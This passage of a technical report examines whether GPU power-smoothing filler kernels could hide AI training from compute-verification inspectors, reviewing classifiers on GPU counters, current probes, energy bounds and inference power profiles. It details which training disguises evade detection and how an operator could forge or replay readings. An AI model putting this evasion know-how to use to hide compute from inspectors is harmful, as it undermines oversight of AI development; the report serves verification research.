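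Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs, 421, used some kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows, described each window by 166 numbers, and fed these to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the windows as training or not training.

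That accuracy is high for such slow readings, but 3.1% of the windows without training caused a false alarm. At the same rate, about 300 GPUs on a 10,000-GPU inference site would look like training in any one window, so an inspector would have to combine results from many windows before acting. Combining results from many GPUs would help less with a disguised job, because the GPUs in a synchronous job behave alike. If a filler caused the classifier to miss training on one GPU, it would probably do the same on the others.

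The classifier relies heavily on changes over time because Rahman and Tajdari found that other work can have the same arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) as training. They tried 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. The stage of the classifier that separates training from inference therefore ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses the shape and periodicity of the signals instead. A filler changes the shape and periodicity of the power signal. It is hard to say how much this matters, because even without a filler, readings taken once a second can't follow a 1 Hz cadence. The classifier may depend mostly on slower changes, some of which, like the dips at checkpoints, a filler would also remove.

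#### The disguise nearest to a filler

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. In one family, a feedback controller regulates the GPU's utilisation. This loosely resembles a filler, which also tries to keep a reading near a chosen level. However, a filler regulates power and adds work in the gaps, while the controller manipulates the training job's utilisation.

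The original classifier, which had learned only from undisguised work, detected none of this training. After also learning from examples of the disguise, it detected all of it. In a third test, it learned from the other disguises but not this one, and detected 80.4%. The last figure is the most useful for judging an unfamiliar filler, but it comes from a single version of the disguise. Detection rates varied widely when Rahman and Tajdari held out other families in the same way. The classifier detected 59.1% of training at low utilisation. The lowest rate, 42.6%, was for a disguise whose designers could examine the classifier. This disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and diluted the training with inference. The average rate was 95.2% across families designed without access to the classifier and 92.2% across all families.

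The jump from 0 to 100% suggests that an inspector should train a classifier on recordings of the known fillers. The classifier would also need recordings of inference with a filler running alongside it. Otherwise it might treat the filler as a sign of training and flag any site that smooths its power.

For jobs on several GPUs, the detection rate for unfamiliar disguises was at least 99.6%. These jobs used at most eight GPUs in one server, so this rate may not hold for a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of the result to patterns in NVLink traffic, which is not one of their nine signals. The classifier could only have detected this traffic indirectly, for example through its effects on utilisation or power, and a filler might hide those effects.

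#### Comparing GPU power with wall power

Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether the GPU's power readings agreed with an independent meter. They connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug, ran 49 workloads and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For the idle computer and 12 ordinary workloads, the best fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 W,

with a typical error of 38 W. The slope close to 1 means that an extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about an extra watt at the wall. The 76 W is the rest of the computer.

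Across all 49 workloads, the slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 W, because some of the disguises gave the CPU a lot of work. Power outside the GPU was 180 to 230 W for those disguises, compared with 68 to 80 W for ordinary AI and scientific work. The controller was not one of those disguises. Comparing server power with reported GPU power might also expose some fillers. Firefly and Oracle's filler rely on the CPU, so they should raise server power by more than they raise reported GPU power. Meta's filler doesn't rely on the CPU and would probably leave no such gap. The inspector would need a baseline for each job, because training jobs differ in how much they use the CPU.

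### What a current probe adds

Three months later, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements that didn't rely on the operator. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second in five-second traces. Their 930 ordinary traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

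A two-stage random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on language models absent from its training data. Labelling everything as training would have scored 55%. Accuracy fell only to 94.6% when the sampling rate was cut to about 38,000 readings a second, because almost all of the useful variation was below 20 kHz. At two bytes per reading, the lower rate would reduce the data that 10,000 GPUs produce from 200 GB to less than 1 GB per second.

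The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of arithmetic, but the update reads every weight, changes it slightly and writes it back, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. It appears in the trace as a short, quiet interval. Inference has no such step. The probe doesn't respond below 34 Hz, so it measures ripple in the current and not the steady level. Gargiulo and Kulp define the depth of the dip as

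1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the ripple) / (median ripple).

A steady trace scores about 0. In the hardest case tested, LoRA diluted with inference, the median score was 0.68, although the update took up only about 1% of the recording.

They recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. The table gives 95% intervals for the detection rate of a classifier trained only on ordinary traces and of one also trained on the other three disguises. For four of the models, the last column compares training speed with that of ordinary training of all the weights.

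| Kind of disguise | Detected by the ordinary classifier | Detected after learning from the other disguises | Loss of training throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

For diluted LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip directly. When the classifier labels a trace as inference, the rule changes the label to training if the dip is deep enough and most of its power is at low frequencies. This raised detection to 90–100% for the ordinary classifier and 98–100% for the other. They set the threshold so that the rule caused no new false alarms in their ordinary traces, but it caused some in traces held out of the calibration.

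Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the probe makes these disguises substantially harder. The comparison with NVML is imperfect because the two studies used different versions of diluted LoRA, and only Rahman and Tajdari's version exploited knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp also misquote the NVML study's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, which is that study's overall accuracy. The correct average is 92.2%. The probe study's inference traces cover only prompt processing, not the stage in which a model generates its answer word by word. That stage depends much more on memory than on arithmetic, so it might produce quiet intervals of its own and more false alarms.

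### Would a filler hide the weight update?

Meta's and Microsoft's fillers slow training by less than 5%, while the tested disguises reduced throughput by at least 28%. Whether a filler would also cause the probe to give a wrong result depends on what triggers the filler.

Firefly starts when block activity falls. The kernels that update the weights keep their blocks on the SMs even while they wait for memory, so block activity should stay high and Firefly should stay off, which would leave the dip in the trace. Meta's filler yields only when its Tensor Core instructions slow down. The weight update makes little use of the Tensor Cores, so this filler would probably keep running during the update and add its own load.

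The added load might not restore the ripple. A continuous stream of identical instructions could draw a high but very even current, and the probe responds only to variation. The stalls might then appear as quiet intervals of a few tenths of a second, once per iteration, which would be easier to find than the update. A filler built from many short kernels would produce ripple at the rate those kernels start and stop. Either pattern could help identify a filler, but nobody has published a trace showing which one occurs.

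The update would also be much shorter in a large job, which can divide the work among its GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp had one GPU update a whole model. If training stores everything in two-byte numbers, a widely used type of optimiser moves about 14 bytes per weight. Updating a model with 14 billion weights then moves about 200 GB through memory, which takes about 40 milliseconds on an H200. If a trillion weights are spread over 10,000 GPUs, each GPU updates 100 million, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The probe is fast enough to record an update that short, but the 20-millisecond average in the detection rule would almost erase it.

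Neither study tested the most relevant case, a filler in the communication stalls of a job spread over many servers. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, which has no other GPU to wait for. Rahman and Tajdari's servers had up to eight, but GPUs within a server exchange data much faster than servers do, so their stalls were probably shorter than those of a large cluster. They wrote all their disguises in PyTorch and acknowledge that they did not test custom GPU kernels, such as Meta's filler. They also did not test inference that serves many users at once, the workload a filled training run would most need to resemble.

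A useful experiment would run the same multi-server job with and without each type of filler while recording the 100-millisecond counters, the network traffic and the current drawn by a few GPUs. It would also run large-scale inference on the same machines for comparison. Any operator that already uses a filler could do this during an acceptance test.

### When the operator controls the readings

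The inspector receives all counter readings through software. This is manageable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls its own programs but not the host system that reads NVML. An operator that owns the machines, however, can change the monitoring software. It could report invented values, or record the readings from a real inference job and replay them while training. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier does not help against this.

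Readings can also go missing for innocent reasons. DCGM's counters require administrator rights, and an administrator can pause them for all users, typically to let a profiler use the same hardware. The counters return blanks while they are paused. An inspector who relies on the counters would need a rule on how many blanks are acceptable and when.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on. The monitoring program must get its values from a part of the GPU that the operator can't alter. The GPU must sign the readings with a key held in hardware and tie each set to a fresh request, so that old recordings fail the check. The computer must also verify the monitoring program when it starts, so that the operator can't substitute one that labels everything as inference. The study proposes these protections and assumes they are in place, but doesn't build them.

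Comparing the GPU's reported power with an independent meter would catch crude forgeries. An operator who reported 600 W for a GPU drawing 970 W would be off by almost ten times the typical error in the desktop test. But with a filler on, power reveals less about training than the other readings do. An operator could report power truthfully and falsify tensor activity, memory activity and the process list, which a power meter can't verify. Traffic between servers would be better suited to an outside check, because an inspector could measure it at a network switch.

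Another approach is to avoid NVML altogether. Rahman and Tajdari describe *Detecting ML Training Under Untrusted Host and Device via Timing and Memory Observables* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), which covers the case where the inspector trusts neither the GPU nor its host. It uses timing and memory signals that remain informative after strong tampering. A filler could distort the timing signals because it keeps the GPU busy during stalls, but a filler that uses only registers would probably change memory use very little.

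The current probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but it has to stay in place. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would need physical access, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. Their H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable, and GPUs built into dense racks may not have a cable as easy to reach.

An inspector might not need a probe on every GPU, since a synchronous job does much the same thing on every GPU it uses. If a hidden job used 10% of a site's GPUs, 50 randomly placed probes would all miss it only about 0.5% of the time. This assumes the operator can't keep the job off the GPUs that have probes. The inspector could prevent that by moving the probes without notice, or could rely on the job's size if it needs most of the site's GPUs and so can't avoid the probes.

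## What temperature and energy totals can show

The extra electricity a filler uses appears in every energy record of a site, however slow the meter. The illustrative GPU from the acceptance test averages 790 W without a filler and 970 W with one, an increase of 23%. Across 10,000 GPUs that is 1.8 MW, or 43 MWh a day, which costs about $1.6 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same energy reaches the cooling system as heat, so an inspector can measure the increase in several places, but it is much harder to work out what computation used the energy.

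### What sets the energy overhead

A filler adds power only during stalls, so the overhead depends on how much of the time the stalls take up and how far the filler raises the power during them. Suppose a GPU draws P while computing and P − A while waiting, stalls take up a share s of the time, and the fill fraction is φ. Then

overhead = φ·s·A / (P − s·A).

The numerator is the average power the filler adds, and the denominator is the average power without it. The table applies the formula to a GPU that draws 1,000 W while computing and 300 W while waiting.

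| Share of time in stalls | Fill fraction 0.5 | Fill fraction 0.86 | Fill fraction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| 30% | 13% | 23% | 27% |

In the simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a power floor at 90% of TDP raised energy use by only 10.5%. The example filler also holds its GPU at 90% of full power, so the fill level doesn't explain the difference. The production trace in the simulation probably had shorter stalls, or stalls in which power dropped less. At the example GPU's power levels, stalls that took up 16% of the time would raise energy use by the same 10.5%. The percentage may also be calculated for whole racks, where the energy used by processors, fans and other equipment would make it smaller.

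SemiAnalysis estimates that filler kernels cost a gigawatt-scale site tens of millions of dollars a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, such a site spends about $880 million a year on electricity, so the estimate implies an overhead of roughly a tenth at most. This is another sign that the example's 23% is probably high for a job that hides most of its communication.

Any slowdown of training adds to the filler's energy overhead. Ardestani and colleagues put the slowdown from Meta's filler at no more than 3%. If the example filler slowed the job by that much, each iteration would use 26% more energy instead of 23%. Average power doesn't reflect the longer iterations, so the operator should compare energy per iteration as well.

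### Finding the increase in a site's records

A 23% increase in average power is easy to measure if the inspector has a baseline for the same job on the same machines. Turning the filler off for an hour would lower the average power of the 10,000 GPUs by 1.8 MW. Without a baseline, the higher average has many possible explanations. For example, an unfilled job that spent only 4% of its time in stalls would also average about 970 W per GPU.

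Differences between meters can be half as large as the filler's effect. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a year of records from Summit, a machine with 27,756 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The sum of the servers' own power sensors differed from the switchboard meters by 11% on average, but the gap stayed fairly constant as both readings rose and fell together. Changes over time on one meter are therefore more reliable than comparisons between an operator's server readings and an inspector's meter, unless someone has calibrated the two against each other.

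Cooling also changes the total. Summit's site used 1.11 times as much energy as its computing equipment on average, but 1.22 times as much in summer, when it needed chilled water. The season could therefore change a site's total by about 10% with no change in its computing. The type of cooling can matter even more. *Cooling Matters* (2025), which compares two servers with H100 GPUs, reports an average of 5.2 kW for the liquid-cooled server and 6.2 kW for the air-cooled one, whose fans worked harder. That 19% gap is nearly as large as the example filler's overhead.

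Power management also makes power use vary. In a test at Meta, a controller responded to a one-minute surge by lowering the power limits of GPUs on less important jobs. Ardestani and colleagues found that this cut the average power of those servers by about 7%, and the limits stayed in place for six more minutes. An inspector comparing energy totals needs a record of such changes.

### Temperature as a slow average of power

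A GPU and its cooler store heat, so their temperature follows power with a delay. In the steady state,

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance.

*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses this relation to estimate chip temperatures in a program that simulates buildings' energy use. The thermal resistance depends on the chip's packaging and the coolant's flow rate. With an illustrative resistance of 0.05 °C per watt and coolant at 30 °C, the example GPU would settle at about 70 °C without the filler and 79 °C with it.

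The simplest model of the delay has one heat store and one time constant τ. After a step in power, the temperature covers 63% of the distance to its new level in one time constant and 95% in three. If the power swings at frequency f, the temperature swings by the steady-state amount multiplied by

1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²).

For a one-second cadence and a time constant of 10 seconds, this factor is about 0.016. The unfilled GPU's power swings by 360 W above and below its average at the cadence. If that swing were very slow, it would move the temperature by 18 °C each way, but at one cycle per second the temperature moves by only 0.3 °C. The filler reduces that to about 0.04 °C. NVML's standard temperature reading is in whole degrees, so it would rarely show either swing. The 9 °C rise in average temperature remains, because the factor is 1 for a lasting change.

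Slower changes in power show up more clearly in temperature. The largest dips in the Stanford group's trace were about 22 seconds apart, and at that frequency the temperature swing is still a third of its steady-state size. During a 30-second checkpoint at stall power, the example GPU would cool by about 23 °C without a filler and about 3 °C with one. A filler could therefore hide checkpoints in a temperature record that was already too slow to show iterations. That could affect the NVML classifier, which used temperature as one of its signals.

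#### How quickly real hardware responds

Published measurements suggest time constants of a few seconds to a minute, but they come from different hardware. *Utility of transient testing to characterize thermal interface materials* (2008) found that a liquid-cooled test chip came within 2% of its final temperature about 20 seconds after a power step. If one time constant described the whole response, it would be about 5 seconds. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) fitted a model with a single time constant to the GPU in an Apple M5 laptop, with an error below 1 °C. The time constant was 20 seconds for one workload and 45 seconds for another, probably because the fans sped up only under heavier load. A time constant of 5 seconds would leave 3% of a 1 Hz swing, and one of 45 seconds would leave 0.4%.

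Larger GPUs seem to respond on a similar timescale. *GreenDynaMix* (2026) recorded the temperature of a desktop RTX 4090 once a second while it ran two language models. The GPU warmed from idle to a plateau of 70–75 °C within the 160-second recording, which implies a time constant of less than about a minute. The same card levelled off near 50 °C during object detection and during a 3D game. The plateau depends on the workload mainly because the workload determines the power.

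A single time constant leaves out the chip's fast response. *HeatCache* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) models a liquid-cooled GPU as a chain of four heat stores: the chip, its package, the coolant and the radiator. The paper calibrates the model with steps in power but doesn't give the fitted values. The chip stores little heat, so it can warm or cool during a single stall. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes chip temperature changes that develop in less than a millisecond, faster than ordinary monitoring can record. If a tenth of the example GPU's thermal resistance lay between the chip and its package, the chip's temperature would swing by roughly 2 °C each way at the cadence without a filler. A fast sensor on the chip might record this swing, but a thermal camera pointed at the rack would not.

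The coolant's temperature reflects power averaged over a longer time. Each loop in *HeatCache* holds 600 millilitres of water, which takes about 2,500 joules to warm by 1 °C. Without filler, the example GPU's energy use departs from its average by 147 joules per cycle, enough to change the water's temperature by only 0.06 °C. The filler's additional 180 W would warm the water by 1 °C every 14 seconds until the radiator removed the extra heat as fast as it arrived.

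At a large site, the cooling plant can provide a second measurement of average power. The heat that water carries away is proportional to its flow rate times its rise in temperature. If the water warmed by 10 °C with the filler off, it would warm by 12.3 °C at the same flow rate with the filler on. Cooling systems often change the flow, so the inspector would need to measure both flow and temperature. Summit recorded its plant data about every 15 seconds, which is frequent enough to measure average power but far too slow to show the training cadence. This measurement could also reveal power drawn through a cable that bypassed the electrical meter.

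Individual GPU temperatures are less useful without a baseline. *Lit Silicon* compares the temperatures of four MI300X GPUs doing the same work, and the highest median was 1.155 times the lowest. For GPUs near 60 °C, that is a difference of 9 °C, as large as the predicted effect of the filler. No study appears to have published a temperature trace with a filler running, so an operator who recorded one during an acceptance test would provide new data.

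### The same heat from different work

GPUs turn nearly all their electrical power into heat (Lu, Ge et al., 2026, *ETCInfer*). The heat from a multiplication doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the result. A filler kernel that multiplies random matrices can therefore draw the same power and produce the same temperature as a training job that multiplies similar matrices at the same rate.

The amount of energy used doesn't give the number of operations either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also built the cadence detector, measured the energy per operation on an A100 as it multiplied matrices of a fixed size. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from about 50 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

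Most of this range comes from the number format. With everything else fixed, 32-bit floating point, the format that used the most energy, used 13.5 times as much per operation as 8-bit integers, which used the least. The values in the matrices changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because they determine how many transistors switch. Fetching the data from main memory instead of the cache changed it by only 4%, although this would probably matter more for programs that do less arithmetic per byte. The GPU's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not control it and estimated a factor of 1.5 from other sources.

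### How much computation an energy total leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues summarise this uncertainty in a bound called β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the energy total, as a share of what the machine could do over the same period in the declared number format. They assume that the inspector trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and that the operator controls everything else.

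The derivation starts by dividing the total energy E into three parts:

E = r_d·C_d + r_h·C_h + E₀.

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are their average energy costs, and E₀ is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The inspector measures only E. Honest work could use at most r_d,max·C_d + E₀,max, so the inspector has grounds for suspicion only if the total exceeds that figure. Hidden work escapes suspicion if

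C_h ≤ [(r_d,max − r_d)·C_d + (E₀,max − E₀)] / r_h.

The numerator is the gap between what honest work might have cost and what the declared work did cost. In the worst case the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all have their lowest possible costs. Dividing by the machine's capacity C_max gives the energy term:

β_energy = u·(r_d,max − r_d,min)/r_h,min + ΔE₀/(r_h,min·C_max).

Here u = C_d/C_max is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and ΔE₀ is the range of possible overhead energy. More declared work makes the energy term larger but leaves less time for hidden work, which can be at most (1 − u)·γ, where γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. The bound β is the smaller of the energy and time limits, and the headline value is the maximum of β over all u.

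For declared work in a 16-bit format, the A100's cost per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit work cost at least 0.51 picojoules per operation and could run twice as fast, and the overhead had a range of 41.2 W. At u = 0.42 the energy term is

0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16,

where 312 is the A100's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The time limit is also 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, so this is the worst case. A value above 1 is possible because hidden work can use the faster format.

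The figure of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic, since a real job might be unable to reach all three extremes at once. Kimpson and colleagues also compared a run that combined declared and hidden work with an honest run of nearly equal energy. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the GPU's capacity without failing the energy test, so the true worst case for this setting lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at the lower end, an inspector can't conclude from a matching energy total that nothing else ran.

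More information lowers the bound. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Trusted energy total; declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Inspector reruns the declared work and measures its cost, with the original clock speed and data location known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
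| Overhead is that of a GPU already loaded with work | 0.059 |

The lower values depend on information inspectors don't yet have. No instrument for reading a GPU's clock from outside is ready for use, and without the clock speed, a rerun leaves β at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes the inspector's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a mismatch of 0.2 picojoules, which is plausible for GPUs from different makers, the figure would be about 0.54. The third row assumes restrictions on what the operator is hiding, and no measurement of the declared work can establish that they hold.

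Even 0.059 could matter at a site with 100,000 A100s, where it would correspond to the full output of 5,900 GPUs, or as many as 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year. For comparison, a former US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single GPUs of one model, read the energy from the GPU's own counter, and have not extended the bound to a whole facility. An outside meter would also include cooling and power-conversion losses, which widen the range of overhead. However, the bound uses only total energy, and the timing of the power draw might rule out some hidden work that the total allows.

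### Energy declared as filler

Kimpson and colleagues do not consider fillers, but their reasoning extends to them. If an operator declares that a filler used a certain amount of energy, the inspector has to add that energy to the honest total. If the filler did not run, or ran less than declared, the energy could have paid for real work. This adds a term to the bound:

declared filler energy / (r_h,min·C_max).

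If an A100's declared filler averaged 50 W, β would double from 0.059 to about 0.12 under the strictest assumptions in the table. If the inspector knew only the energy total and the number format, β would rise from 1.16 to 1.31. The filler allowance therefore matters most when the inspector has already narrowed down everything else.

On the example GPU, the filler adds 180 joules to each iteration, while training uses 490 joules above the stall level during the compute phase. At the same energy per operation, the energy attributed to the filler could support 37% as much arithmetic as the training job. A number format that uses less energy per operation would allow more operations, although they would still have to fit into the 300-millisecond stall.

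Energy records cannot rule out this use of fillers, but that is no reason to think that operators use them this way. Useful work is hard to fit into a stall, which is why filler designers settled on dummy arithmetic. The calculation also assumes that the all-reduce leaves the arithmetic units free throughout the stall. An operator would probably recover much less computation than the energy allows.

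To reduce the uncertainty, an inspector could switch the filler off while the declared job continues. The drop in power would show how much energy to attribute to the filler, but not what it computed, since power would fall by the same amount if the filler had been doing useful work. The inspector could also run the declared filler program alone on the same model of GPU and compare the power draw. This should be easier than rerunning training, because a filler is small and needs no training data. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use agreed to within 2–3% across several A100s, so for a 180 W filler the comparison might be accurate to about 5 W if the clock speeds matched.

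To confirm that the filler ran, the inspector would need records of the program, its settings, and its start and stop times on each GPU. Memory counters would help identify a filler that keeps its data in registers, because useful work normally has to load inputs and save results. But these records and counters come from the operator's machines, so they have the same weaknesses as any other readings the operator controls.

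An untested alternative is a filler whose results the inspector can check. The filler would generate its matrices from a random number supplied by the inspector and log a short digest of the results. The inspector would then recompute a sample to check the digests. If they matched, the site must have spent time and energy on the dummy arithmetic, provided that the calculation had no shortcut. Logging must not delay the filler's exit when training resumes.

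The choice of smoothing method also affects how much energy an operator has to explain. The GB200's lifetime counter depends partly on the extra energy its power floor consumes, so it could be used to roughly check how much energy an operator attributes to the floor. Rack-level storage leaves much less energy to attribute to smoothing, but it can also remove the training cadence from the facility meter's readings.

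## Whether filled training can pass for inference

On a slow power meter, a training run with a filler can look the same as serving a model at full load all day. A faster meter or records of what the site produced may reveal the difference. Whether filled training passes for inference therefore depends on what someone is claiming.

The claim that filler hides the training cadence means that a particular detector finds no persistent rhythm with a particular meter. The power may still vary widely, as it did with the disguise that best evaded the tracker built by Kimpson and colleagues. That disguise varied the work in each iteration. The claim that the trace is flat means that power, averaged over some interval, stays within some band. The illustrative GPU with a filler stays within a 10% band, apart from the brief dip when the filler starts, but still has a clear cadence. The claim that the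 trace resembles inference is more demanding, because its average level, fast fluctuations and changes over the day would all have to match the service that the operator declared.

### How much power inference draws

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prompt processing, or prefill, the GPU works on all the prompt's tokens (pieces of text) at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During token generation, or decode, it produces the response one token at a time and reads the model's weights from memory at every step. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that GPUs draw 80–90% of TDP during prompt processing and 40–60% during token generation. But *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) reports that generation power rises with the number of requests in the batch, reaching about 95% of TDP. Batch size probably explains the difference, since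 the GPU does more arithmetic per read of the weights when the batch is larger. A busy server usually mixes the two phases, because it starts new requests while still answering others.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 serving runs on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs, measuring power every 100 milliseconds. Power rose with load until the GPU reached its limit, after which more work only lengthened waits. For a model with 32 billion weights on one A100, raising the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 raised power only from about 350 to 400 W. Across all the models and GPUs in that test, the same change cut the energy per token by a factor of at least 17. The A100 must therefore have produced at least 19 times as many tokens per second for 14% more power, so a GPU's power is a poor guide to how many users it is serving.

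*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power drawn by whole servers, each with four H100s and two CPUs. With a Llama 3 model of 70 billion weights, a server's power levelled off near 2.8 kW. That is 80% of the 3.52 kW that the GPUs and CPUs are rated to draw together, but if the CPUs drew only their combined idle power of 128 W, the GPUs averaged 668 W each, or 95% of TDP. An honest inference site could therefore run its GPUs almost as hard as the example filler does, at 97%.

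### How requests and daily demand change it

When requests arrived affected the shape of the power trace more than anything else Wang and colleagues varied. They replayed two stretches of recorded traffic to the same model on two H200s. During the steady stretch, both GPUs stayed near their limit, and 90% of the readings fell within a band about 20 W wide. During the bursty stretch, the pair kept switching between about 280 W at idle and 1.1 kW while serving. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports abrupt changes of 50 to 150 W on a single A100 during inference.

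Most of this fast variation would average out at a large site. Suppose 5,000 pairs of H200s ran independently, with each pair spending half its time at 280 W and half at 1,100 W. Their total power would average 3.45 MW, with a standard deviation of 29 kW, or 0.8%. In synchronised training, power rises and falls on all the GPUs together, so a 5.7% swing on one GPU is still a 5.7% swing across 10,000.

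In the cadence study, Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the simulated inference a noisy background by modelling the whole load as one serving instance. They note that independent copies of a model would fluctuate much less in proportion to their total power. Real inference may therefore be much flatter than their simulation, which would make a leftover training cadence easier to detect but a flat trace less suspicious.

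Inference demand follows a daily cycle even when requests from many users are combined, because many of them keep similar hours. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1 MW inference site with 284 servers, using their own power measurements and request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and dropped at weekends. With 40% of the servers busy on average, power averaged 0.39 MW with a standard deviation of 0.11 MW. With 80% busy, the daily pattern was weaker because all the servers were often in use, and about 15% of requests went unserved. The standard deviation was still 0.13 MW, about a fifth of the 0.66 MW average.

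### Inference that is steady or periodic

Some inference has no users waiting for it, such as summarising an archive or testing a new model on a long list of questions. The next request is always ready, so these offline batches can keep GPUs busy at any hour. When Vercellino and colleagues submitted all the prompts at once, power rose almost immediately and, with more than about 325 prompts, levelled off at 2.8 kW. Those runs lasted at most 85 seconds and some had sharp dips, so they are better evidence of the power level than of its steadiness. Wang and colleagues found that prompts of 2,048 tokens kept an H200 within a few per cent of its 700 W limit.

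A site with a long enough queue of batch inference could draw nearly constant power for weeks. A meter that reports ten-minute averages could not distinguish this from filled training at the same power level. A faster meter might not help if the filler kept power during stalls close to its level during computation. An operator running filled training could then declare it as batch inference, and power data alone would not disprove the claim.

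Inference power can also be periodic. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, requests that had started together tended to finish together and be replaced at about the same time, so the power pattern repeated with each new group. With 32 requests in progress, the time between replacements, or "batch-turnover period", ranged from 2.5 to 26.4 seconds, depending on the model and the GPUs. The shortest periods correspond to about 0.4 Hz, which is inside the band that the cadence tracker searches. On four A100s, power jumped by about 400 W at each turnover, from a floor of 1.15 kW, while newer GPUs running the same model showed only small fluctuations.

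A facility meter would record this rhythm clearly only if many servers finished requests and started new ones in sync, which seems unlikely with ordinary user traffic. A batch job that started on all the servers at once might keep them in sync for a while, until differences in response length made their timing drift.

### What a filler leaves out

A constant filler holds power at a level the operator chose in advance, which can remove the dips that reveal training. But inference power varies with user requests, while a constant filler draws the same power at 4 a.m. as at noon. A filler programmed to vary its power would still answer no requests, so records of requests served are a better test than the shape of the power trace.

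The table compares the example of filled training with the two kinds of inference. The traffic entries are expectations based on how the systems work, not measurements.

| | Training with a constant filler | Interactive inference | Offline batch inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | 97% of TDP in the example | Depends on load; about 95% of TDP when very busy | About 95% of TDP with large batches |
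| Variation within seconds | Small dips at the cadence, in step on all GPUs | Irregular; mostly averages out over many servers | Small, or periodic if batches turn over together |
| Response to demand | None | Daily and weekly cycle, weaker when servers are full | None while the queue lasts |
| Traffic between GPUs | Bursts across the whole job in each iteration | Frequent exchanges within the group that runs each copy of the model | Frequent exchanges within each group |
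| Product | Changed weights | Responses to outside users | Stored responses that an inspector can sample |

### Why flat power is not evidence of concealment

An honest operator may have no choice about smoothing its power draw. Ontario's limit of ±0.25% applies to a data centre regardless of what it computes, and the capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks smooth any load they run. A site with thousands of independent inference servers might also draw nearly constant power from second to second without any smoothing.

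Flat power is evidence of hidden training only to the extent that it is more common among sites that hide training than among honest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 sites declaring inference secretly train models. If 80% of those and 40% of the honest sites had flat power, 40 sites with flat power would be hiding training and 380 would not. Finding flat power at a site would raise the chance of hidden training there from 5% to about 10%. If grid rules led every site to smooth its power, the chance would stay at 5%, and inspectors would need other tests.

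*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The paper treats classifying workloads from measurements such as power as a useful supplement, but too coarse to establish compliance by itself. A filler interferes mainly with the sensors. It does not change what the engineers know or add to the traffic that a network tap records.

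### Inspecting a site that reports a flat 9.7 MW

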